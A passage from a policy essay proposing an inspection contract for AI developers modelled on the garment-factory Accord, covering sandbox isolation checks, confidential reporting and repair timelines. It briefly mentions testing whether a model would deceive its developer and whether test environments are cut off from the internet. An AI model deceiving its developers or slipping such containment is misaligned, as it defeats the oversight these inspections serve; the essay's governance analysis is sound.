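The closest AI equivalent of the Accord would turn a purchasing pledge by hospitals and banks into a binding contract. They would agree to use only developers that accept independent inspection and fix the problems inspectors find. At least one union or watchdog should sign as a full party, not a witness, so that it could take a hospital to arbitration for continuing to buy from a developer that refused to make the fixes. A party to a contract can normally enforce it without proving the kind of financial loss that nonprofits must show under California's unfair competition law.

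Inspectors should start with things an engineer can check. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, an inspector could have tested whether OpenAI's test environment was cut off from the internet and whether a security alert would stop a test. These are the closest equivalents in AI to checking whether a fire exit is locked. Engineers have long known how to calculate the load on a column, but there is no agreed test for whether a model would deceive its developer, which makes that much harder to inspect.

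Unlike the Accord's inspectors, AI inspectors couldn't publish everything they found. A report explaining how to get past a model's safeguards against biological weapons would help anyone who wanted to build such a weapon. If inspectors took copies of a model's weights back to their offices, thieves would have another place to steal them from. Inspectors would probably have to work on the developer's premises, give the full report to a regulator and publish only a summary.

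Such secrecy is easy to abuse. When METR investigated OpenAI's agents, OpenAI set the period METR could examine and could remove most non-public information from the report. Suppose inspectors find that Larkspur, the imaginary developer, left its model weights open to 300 contractors. Larkspur could reasonably keep the contractors' login system secret, but not how many contractors had access. A regulator or an arbitrator should decide disputes over what to withhold, because a company will be tempted to call anything embarrassing a security risk.

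Repairs would also have to be much faster than under the Accord, where factories had fixed about a fifth of their problems after two years. An AI developer might replace its best model several times in that period. Inspecting a company's test environment and security would therefore be more useful than inspecting each model, because the company can use the same systems for many models.

The Accord's main penalty would be harder to copy, because AI buyers have few developers to choose from. Buyers could start with a smaller penalty, such as refusing to buy a developer's next model until the developer fixes the problems inspectors found in the systems used to test its last one.
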